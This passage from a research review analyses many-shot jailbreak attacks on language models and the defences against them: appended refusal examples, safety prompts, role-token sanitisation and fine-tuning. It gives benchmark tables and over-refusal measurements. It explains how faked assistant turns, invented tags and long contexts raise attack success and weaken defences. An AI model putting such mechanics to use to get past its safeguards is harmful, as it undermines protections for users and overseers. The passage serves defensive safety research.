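| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

Ten refusals inserted by the older method lowered Llama's HarmBench rate only to 55.0%. Chen and colleagues label the table's results as coming from 32 harmful demonstrations, but elsewhere they report the same undefended HarmBench rate for Llama with 64. The defended rates stayed about as low throughout the range from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

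The defence increased over-refusal only slightly on the two models tested. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On a second set of harmless questions, Llama's rate rose from 8.0% to 8.4%, while Qwen's doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. A different defence, which fine-tuned Llama, raised its XSTest refusal rate to 28.0%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found that in-context defences usually balance safety and over-refusal better than rule-based checks.

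A low attack success rate might mean that the model lost track of which request to answer, rather than that it refused, because the appended example sits between the request and the reply. Results on ordinary benchmarks make this confusion unlikely. Llama solved 77.8% of a set of school maths problems with the example appended, compared with 78.1% without it.

### How one example can outweigh many

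Chen and colleagues explain the recovery with the implicit fine-tuning theory, in which the refusal acts as a gradient step that opposes the harmful ones. They write the total shift in the activation at the request as the sum of a harmful and a safe part:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harmful}}(x)+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

The second term must be zero at the request's own tokens. The refusal example comes after the request, and tokens can't attend to later text, so the request's activations are the same with or without the example. The example can have an effect only at its own tokens and at the assistant-start tokens that open the real reply.

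This makes the result more useful for locating the failure, because the model starts refusing again while the harmful demonstrations' changes to the request's activations are still in place. Refusal can therefore be restored without patching clean activations into the request's tokens. If the model is refusing because the request is harmful, then at later tokens it must either use a harm signal that survived or work out the harm again from the words of the request.

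That inference depends on the refusal being selective, which the over-refusal tests only partly support. Chen and colleagues don't report how the model responds to a harmless request after a long run of harmful demonstrations followed by an example refusal. If the model refused that request too, the example would be causing blanket refusal in such prompts, and the recovery would be weak evidence that the model still recognised harm.

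The refusal example's position is also a problem for the gradient explanation. Many small gradient steps add up to nearly the same total in any order, but moving the refusal greatly changed its effect. The table gives Llama's attack success rates for three positions. The next column gives each drop in log-odds as a share of the drop at the end position, with HarmBench first and AdvBench second. The last column shows the shares expected if each later demonstration reduced the weight of earlier evidence by 8% (a discount factor of 0.92).

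| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench | Share of the end effect | Discount of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | 6%, 7% | 7% |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% | 23%, 25% | 26% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

A single discount fits both sets of requests closely, assuming that the prompts contained 32 demonstrations. (If they contained 64, the discount would be about 0.96.) But as with the order effects that Dai and Patel found, a constant discount can't easily explain why longer attacks keep getting stronger. Qwen's undefended success rate rose from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5% at 256.

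A single refusal at the end of the prompt divided Llama's odds of a harmful answer by about 40 on HarmBench. Recency alone doesn't explain such a large effect. Bayes' rule can account for it if the usual Assistant would refuse the request in the example about 90% of the time and the compliant character only about 2% of the time. Strong evidence combined with recency explains the result at least as well as an opposing gradient step, and it doesn't require the unusually large gradient that Chen and colleagues propose but do not measure. A very large step could make order matter, but their derivation assumes small steps.

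In the comparison of positions, the end position differs from the others in more than recency because it is the only one after the request. Placing the refusal directly before the request would separate the two factors. Appending a harmless question with an ordinary answer instead would show whether the refusal itself matters or whether any interruption of the pattern would have the same effect.

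Copying could also help bring refusal back, since the nearest earlier assistant turn now begins with an apology, but only if something else made the copying depend on whether the request is harmful. Plain copying should be strongest when the refusal is the only demonstration in the prompt, yet the models still answered most harmless requests in the over-refusal tests.

Researchers could further test whether copied words of refusal bring refusal back by appending an example that explains why a request is dangerous but contains no stock refusal phrases. If this stopped many-shot attacks as well as the original refusal did, copied words could not be the cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separated refusal phrases from explanations when fine-tuning base models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless requests after training on refusals with both parts, and 71% after training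 on explanations alone. On two sets of harmful requests, it complied with 2% after training on both parts and 2–6% after training on explanations alone. The paper reports that explanations also have an advantage when the examples are in the prompt.

The same defensive example also cut the success rate of two escalating multi-turn attacks to 0.0% on all four models. One of those attacks had succeeded on every AdvBench request against GPT-4o. Neither attack depends on a run of answered harmful requests, so the example may strengthen refusal in general without reversing the specific change that harmful demonstrations cause.

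### When examples weaken a safety prompt

Developers often combine examples with written safety instructions, and the two can interfere. In their February 2026 study, Wang and colleagues added three examples after either their role instruction or their task instruction. The examples were either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. The attacks used roleplay, forced openings and similar templates, not harmful demonstrations. The table shows how the examples changed the rate of safe replies on AdvBench, in percentage points.

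| Model | Role, ordinary examples | Role, refusals | Task, ordinary examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang and colleagues recommend adding examples to role instructions but not to task instructions. The advice about task instructions has better support. Their average gain of about two points for role instructions excludes the reasoning mode, while their average loss for task instructions includes it. Over all five rows, the change for role instructions is +0.1 points with ordinary examples and −0.9 with refusals. Averaged over all four datasets, every combination lowered safety, by 0.6 to 4.0 points.

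Their explanation, that examples draw attention away from a task instruction, doesn't account for the difference. Their formula for this loss of attention uses only the lengths of the instruction and the examples, so it predicts the same loss for a role instruction of similar length. The persona account is consistent with the difference, since safe replies are more direct evidence about who is speaking, but nobody measured attention or activations here.

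Position may be part of the problem, because the instructions and examples all came before the attack. *MINE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text inside a document to try to take over the model. When attacks were adapted to each defence, their success rate against a written reminder rose from 61% in short contexts to 98% in long ones. Against a "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted text, it rose from 16% to 40%.

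Refusal steering seems to withstand long prompts better than a safety system prompt does. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the two protected a model about equally well when prompts were short. As padding lengthened the prompts, the system prompt became less effective and eventually did worse than no instruction at all, while steering kept working. This suggests that the layers after the steering point can still produce refusal in a long prompt, but that the signal reaching them weakens. That fits the refusal-direction account, although the padding did not consist of harmful demonstrations.

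### Training against many-shot prompts

A developer can also train the model to keep refusing. Ackerman and Panickssery combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, in which the company hosting the model strips the special role tokens from users' text, so an attacker has to mark the turns of the fake conversation with invented tags. The table gives the slope of the shot curve on a logarithmic scale. A negative slope means that more demonstrations make the harmful reply more likely.

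| Test set | Sanitisation alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning mainly changed the slope. When the attacks used invented tags, fine-tuning raised the intercept from 0.05 to 0.10 on the first set, but by 0.03 or less on the others. Sanitisation alone also flattened the slope on all three sets of harmful requests, but not on insults.

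Ackerman and Panickssery think Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope partly because their training data lacked attacks with invented tags. They say a model fine-tuned without such examples does not generalise beyond its training set. Even so, they project from the remaining slope on the first set that jailbreaks would return at about 256 demonstrations, which is four times more text than their model's context window could hold.

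Sanitisation also helps identify the cause of the attack. With 48 demonstrations from the first set, a judge model rated 56% of the untuned model's replies appropriate when the attack used real role tokens and 99% when it used invented tags. The harmful text was of the same kind and about the same length, so neither its content nor its length can explain the attack by itself. The model apparently has to read the text as an assistant's earlier turns. This is consistent with the model adopting a persona or inferring a task, but also with copying heads that attend to earlier assistant-start tokens. For insults, invented tags raised the share of appropriate replies only from 4% to 27%, so real tokens aren't always necessary. Ackerman and Panickssery also suspect that their small model failed to understand the invented tags, in which case sanitisation would help larger models less.

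The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before. It also learned a new task from examples as well as the original model did, labelling strings of ones and zeros by a rule the prompt never stated. A model can therefore become resistant to harmful demonstrations without losing its general ability to learn from a prompt, though the training data included number-sequence tasks meant to protect that ability. Its style got somewhat worse, since judges preferred the original model's replies in long, harmless conversations by more than two to one.

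Steering with vectors that represented whether the user or the assistant was speaking either had no effect on the attack or disrupted normal processing as well, at every strength tested. This is weak evidence against the idea that a single "who is speaking" direction controls the effect, although a poor choice of vector would give the same result.

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, cover different tests. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In multi-turn tests it did about as well as Mythos 5, and the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat site improved its handling of harm. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, describes updated multi-turn tests and reports safety results similar to those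 of Sonnet 4.6. An overall score on multi-turn tests can't separate the intercept from the slope, because that requires repeating the same requests after increasing numbers of harmful demonstrations.
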